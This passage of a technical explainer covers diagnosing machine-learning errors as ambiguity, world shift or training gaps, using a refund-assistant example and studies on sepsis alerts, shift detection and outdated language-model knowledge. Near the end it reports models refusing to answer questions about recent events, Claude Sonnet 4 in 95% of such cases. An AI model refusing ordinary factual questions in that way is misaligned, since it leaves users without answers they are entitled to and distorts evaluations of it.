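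That "if" is a strong condition. If all ten clerks knew that 60% of these customers were inside the period, all ten could sensibly say "yes", and the votes would have zero entropy even though nobody could expect to be right more than 60% of the time. This is why the clerks give a probability as well as an answer. When the true answers come out later, counting them is better than counting votes. For the shop's 200 undated tickets in May, the order records would show that 120 customers, also 60%, were inside the period.

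Ten votes also give only a rough estimate of how opinion is split. If 6 out of 10 are "yes", the 95% confidence interval for the true share of "yes" runs from about 31% to 83% (by Wilson's method). The best possible accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 83%, and the entropy from 0.45 to 0.69 nats. If all clerks were evenly divided, a sample of ten would still produce a majority of six or more about three times in four. Even a unanimous vote of ten is compatible with about a quarter of all clerks disagreeing. A hundred votes split 60 to 40 would narrow the interval to between 50% and 69%.

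Few teams can ask a hundred people about one ticket, but they may be able to ask ten people about each of several hundred tickets and estimate the average agreement. Averaging the majority shares would give too high a figure, because ten votes from an evenly divided group have an average majority of 62%. It is fairer to take the majority answer of five people and count how many of the other five agree with it. This can't be done with a dataset that has only one label per case. Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* that a lack of variation in a dataset doesn't mean that people would agree.

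### Adding the missing detail

The clerks' notes list the facts that could change the answer. The second test is to write one version of the input for each plausible value of such a fact, check with the experts that every version now has a single answer, and run the model on all of them. A language model's answers vary between runs, so it should answer each version several times. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the headphones, also helps show whether any change of wording is enough to change the answer.

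In May the refund assistant still follows January's 30-day policy, so the results would be:

| Added detail | Correct answer in May | Assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bought 5 days ago | Yes | Yes |
| Bought 20 days ago | No | Yes |
| Bought 7 weeks ago | No | No |

If the customer bought her headphones seven weeks ago, adding that date corrects the assistant's answer, so ambiguity explains that error. But the 20-day version also reveals that the assistant lacks information about the March policy. A team that tested only the customer's own date would have missed this second fault.

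Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, automate this test. One language model writes several clarifications of a question. A second model, which may be the same one, answers each clarified version, and the method pools the answers. The entropy of the pool splits into two parts:

H(q(Y|X)) = I(Y; C|X) + E[H(q(Y|X ⊕ C))]

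Here X is the question, Y the answer, C a clarification, and X ⊕ C the question with the clarification attached. The model's probabilities are q, and H is entropy. The first term on the right, the mutual information, measures how much the answer depends on which clarification the model receives. The second is the average entropy that remains after the model receives a clarification. Hou and colleagues interpret the first term as ambiguity and the second, roughly, as the model's ignorance.

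The algebra is the same as for an ensemble of models, where disagreement suggests ignorance. Here one model answers several versions of the input, so disagreement among its answers suggests that the original input was ambiguous.

Suppose the clarifications of the undated ticket place the purchase inside the 14 days 60% of the time and outside them 40% of the time. If the model answers with certainty, "yes" when the purchase is inside and "no" when it is outside, the total entropy is 0.67 nats, all of it in the first part. If the model instead gives "yes" a probability of 60% in both cases, the total is the same, but all of it is in the second part. Here the model doesn't use the date, so asking the customer for it won't help.

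Hou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real search questions that annotators marked as ambiguous or not. The ambiguity part ranked ambiguous questions above clear ones with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for the plain entropy of the answers. When they replaced the machine-written clarifications with the annotators' own, the AUROC rose to 0.90, so finding the right clarifications seems to be the hard part. Some of the ambiguities in AmbigQA are apparent only to someone who has read a Wikipedia page or two. On a set of instructions with more obvious ambiguities, the method scored 0.81 without human help.

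### When clarification supplies knowledge

In the same test, clear questions had an average ambiguity score of 0.28, compared with 0.67 for ambiguous ones. Ideally, clear questions would score zero. Some of the 0.28 is probably noise from estimating probabilities with ten sampled answers. A model that doesn't know an answer may also guess differently each time the wording changes, and the formula counts that as ambiguity.

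Clarification can also correct a model that lacks knowledge. If somebody adds "the shop never refunds gift cards" to the gift-card ticket, the assistant will probably get it right. But the original ticket was not ambiguous, because every clerk who knew the policy would have said "no". The addition supplied a fact the model should have learned in training. A clarification should therefore give details of the case, such as a date, a country or a patient's age, and leave out general facts that any expert would know. Even these details can act as hints, so an improvement is evidence of ambiguity only if the experts found the original input ambiguous.

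This affects how to interpret *Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a medical study. The researchers had a language model rewrite clear exam questions in vaguer terms, then gave the vague versions to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A small classifier used each model's internal activations to flag questions as vague. To simulate a patient's clarification, the researchers replaced each flagged question with its original version. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.48 percentage points over three datasets. For example, Llama-3.1-8B went from 48% to 57% on MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions.

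Part of that gain may have come from helping the model recall what it knows, rather than from removing ambiguity. In one vague question, a pregnant woman has pain when urinating and the model must choose how best to help her. The original includes her age, the week of her pregnancy, her blood pressure and the results of a physical examination. Those details narrow down the case, but their clinical wording may also help the model recall the relevant facts, or even the exam question itself. Many real patients couldn't supply them. Two reviewers compared 200 of the rewritten questions with the originals and judged 96% to be validly ambiguous. They didn't try to answer the vague versions, so it isn't clear how many still had one best option among the four.

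The classifier separated vague from clear questions almost perfectly on the MedQA set, so nearly all of the vague questions should have had their missing details restored. Llama still got 43% wrong, and missing details can't explain most of those errors.

The classifier's high scores may not carry over to real questions. The vague versions were shorter and less technical than the originals, so the classifier could have learned to recognize their style. Staliūnaitė and colleagues raise the same concern about another study that compared original questions with rewritten ones. On naturally ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, their own ambiguity predictor reached AUROCs of only 0.69 to 0.73.

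### Several correct answers and chance

Experts can also give different answers when no detail is missing. The three questions below could all split ten clerks 6 to 4.

| Question to the shop | Why the answers differ | What a clarification would do |
|---|---|---|
| Can I still return these headphones? | The purchase date is missing | Settle the answer |
| How can I pay? | Card and invoice are both correct | Nothing, since the question is clear |
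| Will my parcel arrive on Friday? | Nobody can know yet | Improve the odds at best |

The headphones question is underspecified. The parcel question is about an outcome that is random as far as anyone at the shop can tell. Both count as ambiguity. The payment question doesn't, since a model could list every method and be right every time. (It can still produce apparent errors if the answer key contains only one method.)

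Discussion between the experts separates these cases. Clerks who said "card" and "invoice" will agree that both answers are true. For the headphones, they will agree that only one answer can be true for this customer and name the fact that decides it. For the parcel, they may agree on the odds but still have nothing to ask the customer, so the best reply is a probability. Some questions also divide people because of their values or circumstances. Baan and colleagues give the example of whether people should have guns at home.

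*MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) contains 2,042 clear questions that each have several correct answers, such as who the judges were in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent* (642 on general knowledge, 400 on mathematics and 1,000 on common sense). The researchers tested how well different kinds of uncertainty predicted a model's errors on these questions and on questions with one answer. On general knowledge, the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.75 for questions with one answer and 0.68 for those with several. A model that can name all the judges has to divide its probability among their names, so it can look unsure. The more correct answers a question had, the less probability the top one received, although the total for the top five stayed about the same.

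Comparing five complete responses worked much better. Its AUROC, averaged over all tasks, was 0.79 on questions with one answer and 0.78 on questions with several. The score presumably held up because a model that knows the full list gives much the same list each time. The two groups contained different questions, so some of the differences between them may come from difficulty. The newest models in the study were Llama 3 and GPT-4.

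Yang and colleagues also ran Llama-3-8B on AmbigQA. The AUROC of entropy was 0.79 on single-answer questions and 0.76 on ambiguous ones, a smaller drop than on their own general-knowledge questions, where it fell from 0.81 to 0.70. They attribute this to the model picking one reading of an ambiguous question and answering that. A confident answer is therefore poor evidence that the question was clear.

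Input clarification ensembling gives misleading results for questions with several correct answers and for questions about chance. These questions contain nothing to clarify, so the method attributes their entropy to the model's ignorance. Hou and colleagues state the underlying assumption that ambiguity in the input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty.

### Errors on ambiguous questions

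Finding that a question is ambiguous doesn't prove that ambiguity caused the error, because the model's answer may be wrong under every defensible reading. Staliūnaitė and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched any accepted answer, and Llama-3.1-8B still got 40% of AmbigQA's ambiguous questions wrong, compared with 37% of the clear ones. Answers that are wrong under every reading still need the tests for world shift and training gaps. The same grading rule can hide errors. On a small set of contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages, both answers counted as correct, so every model scored 100%.

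The main experiment in that study tested whether knowing if a question is ambiguous helps to predict errors. For five open models, the researchers trained small networks to predict from six measures of uncertainty whether an answer was wrong. One version had separate networks for ambiguous and clear questions and combined their predictions according to how likely the question was to be ambiguous.

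The score for the predictions is the prediction rejection ratio. It is 0 if withholding the answers with the highest predicted risk works no better than withholding answers at random, and 1 if doing so removes all the wrong answers before any right ones. The results below are for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Semantic entropy is the entropy of sampled answers after grouping those that mean the same.

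| Uncertainty measure | Without ambiguity | With predicted ambiguity | With ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Mutual information from repeated prompting | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| All six measures together | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Predicted ambiguity improved semantic entropy and mutual information a lot. The other four measures gained only 0.02 to 0.04 each, and the network that already had all six gained about 0.01. Oddly, the predictions helped more than the labels they were meant to reproduce. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. The ambiguity predictor also works from uncertainty measures itself, so its output may contain direct information about errors. That would help explain the second row, where the labels didn't improve the measure at all but the predictions nearly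 tripled its score. The TriviaQA labels also came from a language model and are probably noisy. The researchers chose their settings on the same data they used to report results, which tends to make results look better than they are.

One of their examples shows both the benefit and the weakness of adjusting for ambiguity. The number of levels in Pac-Man can be given as 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. Semantic entropy alone predicted a 74% chance of error, while a version adjusted for ambiguity predicted 0%. But the estimated probability that the question was ambiguous was only 0.53, hardly more than the 0.44 for the question of how many lines a sonnet has.

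### Whether ambiguity belongs to the input

Some researchers object that there is no fixed amount of ambiguity to find. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two groups of points that overlap when the model uses one feature but separate when it uses two. Adding the second feature removes uncertainty that looked irreducible with only one. Extra features also tend to increase epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more data. Changing the inputs can therefore turn irreducible uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, or the reverse, and they conclude that neither type is absolute.

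The type of model matters too. If somebody fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain however much data there is. *Position* describes one school of thought that calls this error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, and another that calls it epistemic because a curved model could. Chatbots complicate this further because they can ask questions. The refund assistant's uncertainty about the purchase date is irreducible given the conversation so far, but one more message could remove it. *Position* cites an argument from engineering that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" only indicate which uncertainties the modeller means to reduce. It also cites tests in which estimates of the two types of uncertainty were strongly correlated, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

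Baan and colleagues propose separating the source of uncertainty from whether it can be reduced. For example, unclear instructions to annotators cause disagreement in the data. Many people would call this uncertainty aleatoric, but better instructions can reduce it.

One reply is that a diagnosis needs only a stated input and a stated set of possible repairs, not absolute categories. For the headphones ticket, the input might be the customer's message, and the repairs might be asking her, looking up the order or retraining on more tickets. Either of the first two would have helped, but retraining wouldn't. If the shop instead defines the input as the message plus the order record, the same wrong answer counts as a pipeline fault, because the record never reached the model. The assistant needs the purchase date under either definition.

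This works well for the chatbot, where the input is the conversation up to the reply, and asking a question is a repair that creates a new input. If ambiguity covers only errors that no model could avoid, the straight line isn't a problem either, because choosing too simple a model counts as a training gap.

However, the reply leaves out what counts as a good answer. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that the division into reducible and irreducible uncertainty is well defined once someone specifies how heavily each kind of error is penalized, the learning method and how new data will be gathered. The penalty matters for the headphones. An assistant that must say "yes" or "no" will be wrong on at least 40% of such tickets, but one that may say "Yes, if you bought them within the last 14 days" can be right every time from the same input. The way of gathering data matters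 when the proposed repair is retraining, because a thousand more tickets won't teach the assistant the gift-card rule if none of them mentions a gift card.

A supplier could also try to avoid blame by defining the input as the message alone, even if its contract says that the assistant will look up orders. Anyone judging a diagnosis should compare the stated input with what the system was supposed to receive.

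A harder problem is that a model might settle a ticket that ten clerks can't, and nobody can test every possible model to rule this out. Suppose a customer names her exact headphones, which went on sale ten days ago. If she bought them from the shop, she must be inside the 14 days, and a model trained on the shop's catalogue could learn this even if no clerk remembers the launch date. The 60% ceiling therefore holds only if the clerks' votes reflect all the information in the message. If a model that sees the same messages does clearly better than 60% on new tickets, the tickets were less ambiguous than the votes suggested.

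## Testing whether the world has changed since training

If an input has only one right answer, the next possible cause of an error is world shift. Five tests can reveal it, starting with those that use existing records and ending with one that needs new labels.

| Test | Result that suggests world shift | Result that suggests something else |
|---|---|---|
| Plot errors by date | The error rate rose after deployment | It was high from the first week (training gap) |
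| Rerun the unchanged model on reference data | It scores as well as it used to | It scores worse (software fault) |
| Grade wrong answers against the truth at training time | They were right then | They were already wrong (training gap) |
| Train a domain classifier on old and new inputs | It can tell them apart (input shift) | It can't, though relationship shift is still possible |
| Relabel familiar inputs | The right answers have changed (relationship shift) | They haven't, so errors on these inputs are training gaps |

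### Errors by date and the hospital sepsis alert

The plot should show the weekly error rate in a random sample of graded outputs. Complaint counts are a poor substitute because they also rise with traffic. Each case belongs to the week the model answered it, even if the right answer became known a month later. For the refund assistant, errors on goods bought 15 to 30 days earlier would be near zero until March and then jump, while gift-card errors would be there from the start. The two kinds of error need separate lines, because a surge in gift-card tickets could raise the overall error rate even without a policy change.

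It helps to mark known events on the plot. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists changes that can disrupt a medical model, such as new scanners, a merger with rural practices, payment rules that lead doctors to record sepsis more often, and seasons. As with the plant classifier, a dip that returns every year is usually a training gap, so it is worth comparing each month with the same month a year earlier.

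Their main example is an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a medical software company, to warn staff about patients at risk. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported getting too many. Finlayson and colleagues attribute the spurious alerts to changes in the patients' demographics, which would be input shift. They also write that the pandemic altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be relationship shift.

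Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, plotted the model's alerts by week, counting from each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on an average day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it. Total alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients by the end of that period.

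Cancelled operations explain part of the rise in the percentage. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would be 14%. The rest of the increase must come from new alerts, but Wong and colleagues did not measure whether these were correct. Many may have been, because the remaining patients were sicker on average. The plot shows clearly when the change happened, but not how much of it was input shift and how much was relationship shift. To separate the two, doctors would have to review similar fever cases from before and after the first COVID-19 patient.

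The model also had problems before the pandemic. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a test on nearly 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported. However, the hospital used a different definition of sepsis and excluded predictions made after a clinician had intervened. The model sent an alert for almost one patient in five, and most of those patients didn't have sepsis. Some of the false alerts in April 2020 would probably have occurred without COVID-19.

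### Old cases and old answers

Next, the team should run the unchanged model on reference data and grade it against the labels from that time. If the refund assistant still does as well on January's tickets as it did in January, the model and its serving software are probably intact, and the new errors come from changes in the tickets or in the labels used to grade the model. If its score has fallen, the team should go back to the pipeline checks.

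The reference tickets must be ones the model didn't train on, since it may have memorized those. They must also include the kind of ticket that now fails, because a good score on January tickets that contain no gift cards doesn't show whether the model can handle gift card tickets.

The most informative test for individual errors is to grade each wrong answer against what was true at training time. In May, this test would classify the assistant's 100 errors on goods bought 15 to 30 days ago as relationship shift and its 50 errors on gift cards as training gaps. The test requires a record of the earlier facts, such as previous versions of the policy or a database that stores each entry's start and end dates.

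An answer can also match what used to be true by luck, especially if the only options are "yes" and "no". An assistant that approved every return would have been right about the coat in January without learning any rule. The refund assistant refuses to refund the headphones bought seven weeks ago, which is better evidence that it learned the 30-day limit.

Some answers are wrong under both the old rule and the new one. If the assistant had told the coat customer that he had 60 days, it would have failed to learn January's rule, which has since changed. Retraining on the new policy would be necessary but might not be enough, because whatever kept the model from learning the old rule could also keep it from learning the new one. When a kind of input first appeared also matters, because an answer about April's new furniture can be wrong under January's rule and still count as world shift.

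### Comparing old and new inputs

A domain classifier tests for input shift without any right answers. The team takes equal numbers of reference inputs and current inputs, labels each one "old" or "new", and trains a classifier to predict the label. It then tests the classifier on inputs held back from training. If the old and new inputs are alike, the classifier's accuracy will be about 50%. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* converts the accuracy into a measure of shift by doubling it and subtracting one, so 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1.

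Suppose gift cards rise from 5% to 20% of the shop's tickets and nothing else changes. The best classifier would call every gift-card ticket new and every other ticket old. It would correctly label about 20% of the new tickets and 95% of the old ones, an average of 57.5%, which gives a shift of 0.15. A classifier that guessed would average at least 57.5% about one time in fifty on 200 test tickets, but about one time in five on 40. So a small test can easily miss this shift, even though the shift would raise the assistant's error rate by about half.

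A much larger shift can be harmless. If the shop's new contact form adds the same line to the end of every message, the classifier will be right every time, while the assistant may answer exactly as before. Ticket numbers and timestamps have the same effect, so the team should remove them first. It should then look at which features the classifier relies on, since they show what has changed. (A failed join can also make old and new inputs look different, which is one reason to check the pipeline first.)

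The test cannot detect a pure relationship shift. The probability of seeing an input x with the right answer y is

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

Here p(x) describes how common each input is, and p(y | x) describes which answers are right for it. We can learn only about p(x) from unlabelled inputs. When the shop shortened its return period, p(y | x) changed, but customers could keep sending the same messages, so more unlabelled tickets would not help us detect the change.

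In practice, a relationship shift often changes the inputs too. After March, some customers may write "your website says 14 days", and a domain classifier could detect the new wording, but somebody would still have to find out that the policy had changed.

### Detecting harmful shifts with few or no labels

A change in the mix of inputs does no harm if the model makes errors equally often on every kind of input, so teams that get an alarm for every shift will waste time on many that don't matter. For example, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then tested it on each later half-year. The patient data shifted over time, but the model's performance hardly fell.

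Their method, D3M, measures disagreement between models instead of differences between inputs. It trains a network with a range of plausible settings for its last layer, and draws many versions of the model from that range. On batches of familiar data, it records how often the main model's predictions differ from those of the version that disagrees with it most. If the disagreement on a new batch is higher than on nearly all the familiar batches, D3M raises an alarm. It gave few false alarms on the later hospital data. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added more and more older patients to the test data, performance fell clearly and D3M raised alarms.

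The table below shows how often three methods detected a shift known to make the model worse, using 50 unlabelled inputs each time and with the false-alarm rate set at 10%. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the original training data and further training during monitoring.

| Data | Domain classifier | D3M | Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
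| Everyday photographs, collected again (CIFAR-10.1) | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The domain classifier did best on the heart records but no better than chance on the photographs, so failing to detect a shift doesn't prove that the inputs are harmless. D3M's results on the heart records varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the shift relates to the right answers, and it misses a pure relationship shift, as the ensemble from January does.

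Another approach is to predict the model's errors. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a method by Amoukou and colleagues (2024) that trains an estimator of the model's error and checks whether the estimate rises. This method has the same weakness, since an estimator trained in January would predict that the coat answer is right. The same paper describes a method by Prinster and colleagues (2025) that adapts to mild input shifts and classifies harmful shifts as relationship shift or extreme input shift. Telling these two apart reliably requires some true answers.

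Even a small number of true labels can help a lot. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines them with many synthetic labels from another model. Roughly, such a method estimates the deployed model's error using the synthetic labels, then corrects the estimate using the true ones. Suppose the refund assistant disagrees with 5% of the synthetic labels on 5,000 tickets. On 100 tickets that clerks have also answered, its error is 5% by the synthetic labels but 15% by the clerks' answers. The corrected estimate is 5% plus the 10-point difference, or 15%.

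The method raises an alarm when a cautious low estimate of the current error exceeds a high estimate of the original error by more than a chosen amount. It limits false alarms without assuming a particular kind of shift, and because it uses true labels, it can also detect relationship shift. But if the second model also follows January's rule, most of the information about the new policy comes from the clerks, and 100 tickets may not be enough.

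### Relabelling familiar inputs

The direct test for relationship shift is to collect current answers to familiar kinds of input. Clerks could answer 200 recent tickets of types that were common in January, using the current policy, and compare their answers with those given to similar tickets in January. Including tickets about furniture or tents would confuse the test, because a difference in answers could simply reflect a difference in tickets. Having the clerks also answer some of January's tickets under January's policy would help show whether they label more strictly than their predecessors did.

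In the shop's case, the new policy affects a tenth of all tickets, so a sample of 200 would contain about 20 of them. If the policy affected only 1% of tickets, the sample would contain none of them about 13% of the time. It is therefore better to take extra tickets from the groups where errors have risen.

Familiar cases are harder to identify when records have many columns. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, use a domain classifier to find them. They weight each old case in proportion to the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new case in proportion to the probability that it is old. Cases that could only have come from one of the two sets therefore get almost no weight. The researchers then train one model on the weighted old cases and another on the weighted new ones, and use a small decision tree to describe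 where the two models' predictions differ most.

The researchers tried this on a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Trained on Californians, it was right for 81.7% of people in California but only 71.4% in Puerto Rico. The decision tree identified college-educated people in management, business and education jobs. Adding a column for how well each person speaks English raised accuracy in Puerto Rico to 79.7% and shrank the gap from 10.3 points to 2.1. The apparent change in the relationship was largely due to a missing detail, as in ambiguity, and adding it helped without any training data from Puerto Rico.

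The researchers' benchmark, WhyShift, suggests that relationship shift is common in tables of this kind. They examined 169 pairs of data sets where accuracy fell by more than 8 points from one set to the other. In 87.2% of the pairs (the figure in the paper's introduction is 80%), changed relationships accounted for more than half of the fall. This is probably because tables often leave out relevant facts, whereas a photograph usually contains most of what is needed to label it.

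However, most of the comparisons were between places, and a model trained in California and used in Puerto Rico may fail for different reasons than one used in the same place for seven years. Only one of the seven main examples was a shift over time, in public health insurance data from 2010 and 2017. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and changed relationships explained only 13% of that drop. The 87.2% is therefore not a good estimate of how often relationship shift affects an ageing model.

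WhyShift also shows that accuracy on old data can be a poor guide to choosing a replacement model. Across 22 algorithms with many settings each, accuracy in California explained only 19% of the variation in accuracy in Puerto Rico. For an artificial input shift between age groups, the figure was 84%.

### Outdated answers in language models

Language models can repeat old facts as fluently as current ones. Checking whether a model's wrong answer used to be true requires dated facts and the model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,342 facts from Wikidata, a public database that records when many facts began and stopped being true. The facts concern heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organizations and company owners. The researchers wrote 3,511 questions about these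 facts, each for a particular year, and tested six models on them.

They sorted the answers into five main categories. The examples below come from Llama-2-7B, whose cutoff is September 2022. The last column adds the failure type.

| Category | Question | Model's answer | Right answer | Failure type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | Who chaired the Bank of England in 2014? | Carney | Carney | None |
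| Anachronism | Who owned Dynabook in 2020? | Toshiba | Sharp | Training gap |
| Obsolete-current | Who governed Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro | World shift |
| Stale recall | Who coaches PSG in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique | Both |
| Confabulation | Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić | Probably both |

The Dynabook answer is a training gap because Sharp had taken over the company before the model's cutoff, though it can look like world shift because Toshiba once owned it. Wolf was still governor of Pennsylvania at the cutoff, so that answer became wrong only after training. Tuchel had already left PSG by the cutoff, so that answer was out of date even when the model was new, and the club has changed its coach again since. In a confabulation, the fact has changed and the answer matches nobody in the recorded history, although that history may be incomplete.

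Five of the six models gave more anachronisms than obsolete-current answers, which had been right at the model's cutoff. Gemma-2-9B gave 545 anachronisms and only 56 obsolete-current answers. Some of the questions concern past years, so not every anachronism is an old answer given as current. Even so, with counts like these, an outdated answer is weak evidence of world shift until somebody checks the dates. Between 46% and 76% of each model's answers were wrong, concerned unchanged facts and fit none of the five categories. Many of these were presumably about facts the model never learned.

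Elbadry and colleagues also tested whether the models' hidden states, the numbers they compute internally while answering, can be used to detect that a fact has changed. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the hidden states for some facts and tested it on others. They used only questions about years after each model's cutoff year, because the probe could otherwise infer the answer from the year in the question. The probe's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the model. Methods based on uncertainty, correctness or consistency averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, which is close to guessing.

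Uncertainty is a poor signal of stale recall because models often give outdated answers with high confidence. Flagging the answers with the highest entropy missed 55% of stale recalls, and 31% of stale recalls had lower entropy than a typical correct answer. The probe seems to use different information, since its AUROC changed by at most 0.002 when the researchers removed from the hidden states the directions that best predicted correctness and uncertainty.

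It may seem strange that a model's hidden states can contain information about events after its training. One possible explanation is that the training text shows how often a post changes hands or when a term will end. The researchers tested a simple formula based on the first of these:

score = 1 − exp(−ρ × t)

Here ρ is how often the fact changed per year before the cutoff, and t is the number of years since the cutoff. If a club changed its coach four times in the 20 years before the cutoff, ρ is 0.2, and after two years the score is 0.33. On facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, the formula's AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.91 for the probe, so the probe uses more than the rate of change. The probe did worse on facts that rarely appear with dates in a large collection of web text, which fits the idea that it relies on hints about timing.

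The probe also gave anachronisms a lower average score than stale recalls in every model. Both are old answers, but the fact has changed since the cutoff only in a stale recall. A second probe separated stale recalls from confabulations with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. Some of these results rest on few examples. Qwen-2.5 gave only 18 stale recalls, and its AUROC of 0.89 has a margin of error of ±0.11.

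In a simulation, the researchers checked 20% of each model's answers against Wikidata and compared different ways of choosing which ones to check.

| How to choose the answers | Share of stale facts found |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Probe trained on correctness | 29% |
| Entropy of the first word | 45% |
| Rate-of-change formula | 49% |
| Probe trained on changed facts | 63% |

Each check returned the right answer, but a real search would sometimes fail. The probe only estimates whether a fact has changed and cannot supply the new answer.

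These results come from older open models with at most 9 billion parameters and cutoffs no later than June 2024, so they may not hold for today's leading models. The main tests cover four kinds of fact. In a larger set of 18 kinds, the probe averaged 0.82 on kinds it had not been trained on. Using the probe requires access to hidden states, which most companies that sell the use of their models don't provide. Their customers can still use the rate-of-change formula, which requires only a fact's history and a cutoff date.

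### Why a stated cutoff date can mislead

A model's cutoff date is often uncertain. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by asking models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. Nobody could have reliably answered these questions before the events happened. Another model grades each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm then looks for dates after which the average score drops.

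| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Measured drops | Cutoff according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | April 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 | Late 2023 |

Asking a model for its own cutoff is unreliable. The developer's stated cutoff was about right for Grok-4, but GPT-OSS-120B did much worse on events from the last ten months before its stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 for events from February 2023, and to 0.05 for events from December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop marks the end of an early training stage, after which the developer added less data.

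One reason to doubt that explanation is that at least eleven models from nine developers have a drop in the same two weeks of February 2023. So many companies seem unlikely to have ended a training stage at the same time. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in the web text the companies share, would explain the coincidence better.

The scores have other weaknesses. Some questions have only two plausible answers, so a model can guess correctly. Models may also refuse to discuss events after a certain date even if their training text covers them, which makes the measured cutoff too early. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of questions about events after its second drop.

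An uncertain cutoff can change the diagnosis. Elbadry and colleagues used the stated cutoff of December 2023 for Llama-3.1-8B, but LLMLagBench found a drop in March 2023. Suppose a company changed owners in August 2023 and the model names the old one. The error is an anachronism, and therefore a training gap, if the training text ran until December, but it is world shift if the text ended in March. The text may also have run until December but contained little about the last few months, in which case the error is still a training gap.

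One solution is to treat the cutoff as a range and leave undecided any errors about facts that changed within it. When training their probe on the larger set of facts, Elbadry and colleagues similarly allowed the cutoff to be wrong by up to a year in either direction and discarded every training example whose label depended on the exact date. This left 71% of the examples, and the probe's average AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.84.

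## Testing whether training left the case out

If an input has one right answer, and neither the answer nor that kind of input is new since training, the error is a training gap. The next step is to find its cause. Examples of the case may have been missing from the training data or rare in it. Several solutions may have fit the data equally well, so that chance decided which one the model learned, a problem called underspecification. The labels may have been wrong, or the objective, the score that training tries to improve, may have rewarded the wrong answer. The type of model may also be too limited for the task.

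| Source of the gap | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or rare cases | Search the training data, then add targeted examples | Few matches, and a few targeted examples correct the error |
| Underspecification | Retrain with different random seeds | The models do equally well on ordinary test data but differ on the failing cases |
| Wrong labels or objective | Audit what training rewards | The wrong answer scores at least as well as the right one |
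| Model too limited | Train a larger model on the same data | Only the larger model gets the cases right |

The sources of error can overlap. January's training data contained no gift-card tickets, so answering "yes" or "no" to a gift-card refund fits the data equally well. The case is therefore both missing and underspecified, and adding gift-card tickets would fix both problems.

### Searching the training data

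The easiest test is to look for training examples like the failing case. The shop would search January's tickets for "gift card" and synonyms such as "voucher" and "gift certificate". Finding nothing is strong evidence that the case was missing from the training data.

Searching the training data for the wrong answer also helps. If "Yes, you have 30 days" follows thousands of tickets about shoes and kettles, the assistant has probably applied a common answer to a case it doesn't fit. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) attributes some language-model errors to such shortcuts, where frequent patterns in the training text make a wrong continuation more likely than the right one.

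For language models, counting how often a case's wording appears in the training data is a weak guide to whether the model will get it right. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) behind the RedPajama models and counted how often short sequences from each question and answer appeared there. On open questions, the counts for the question predicted whether the model would answer correctly with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The model's own probability for its answer was a better predictor. Answers whose sequences were very common in the training data were often wrong, which fits the shortcut explanation.

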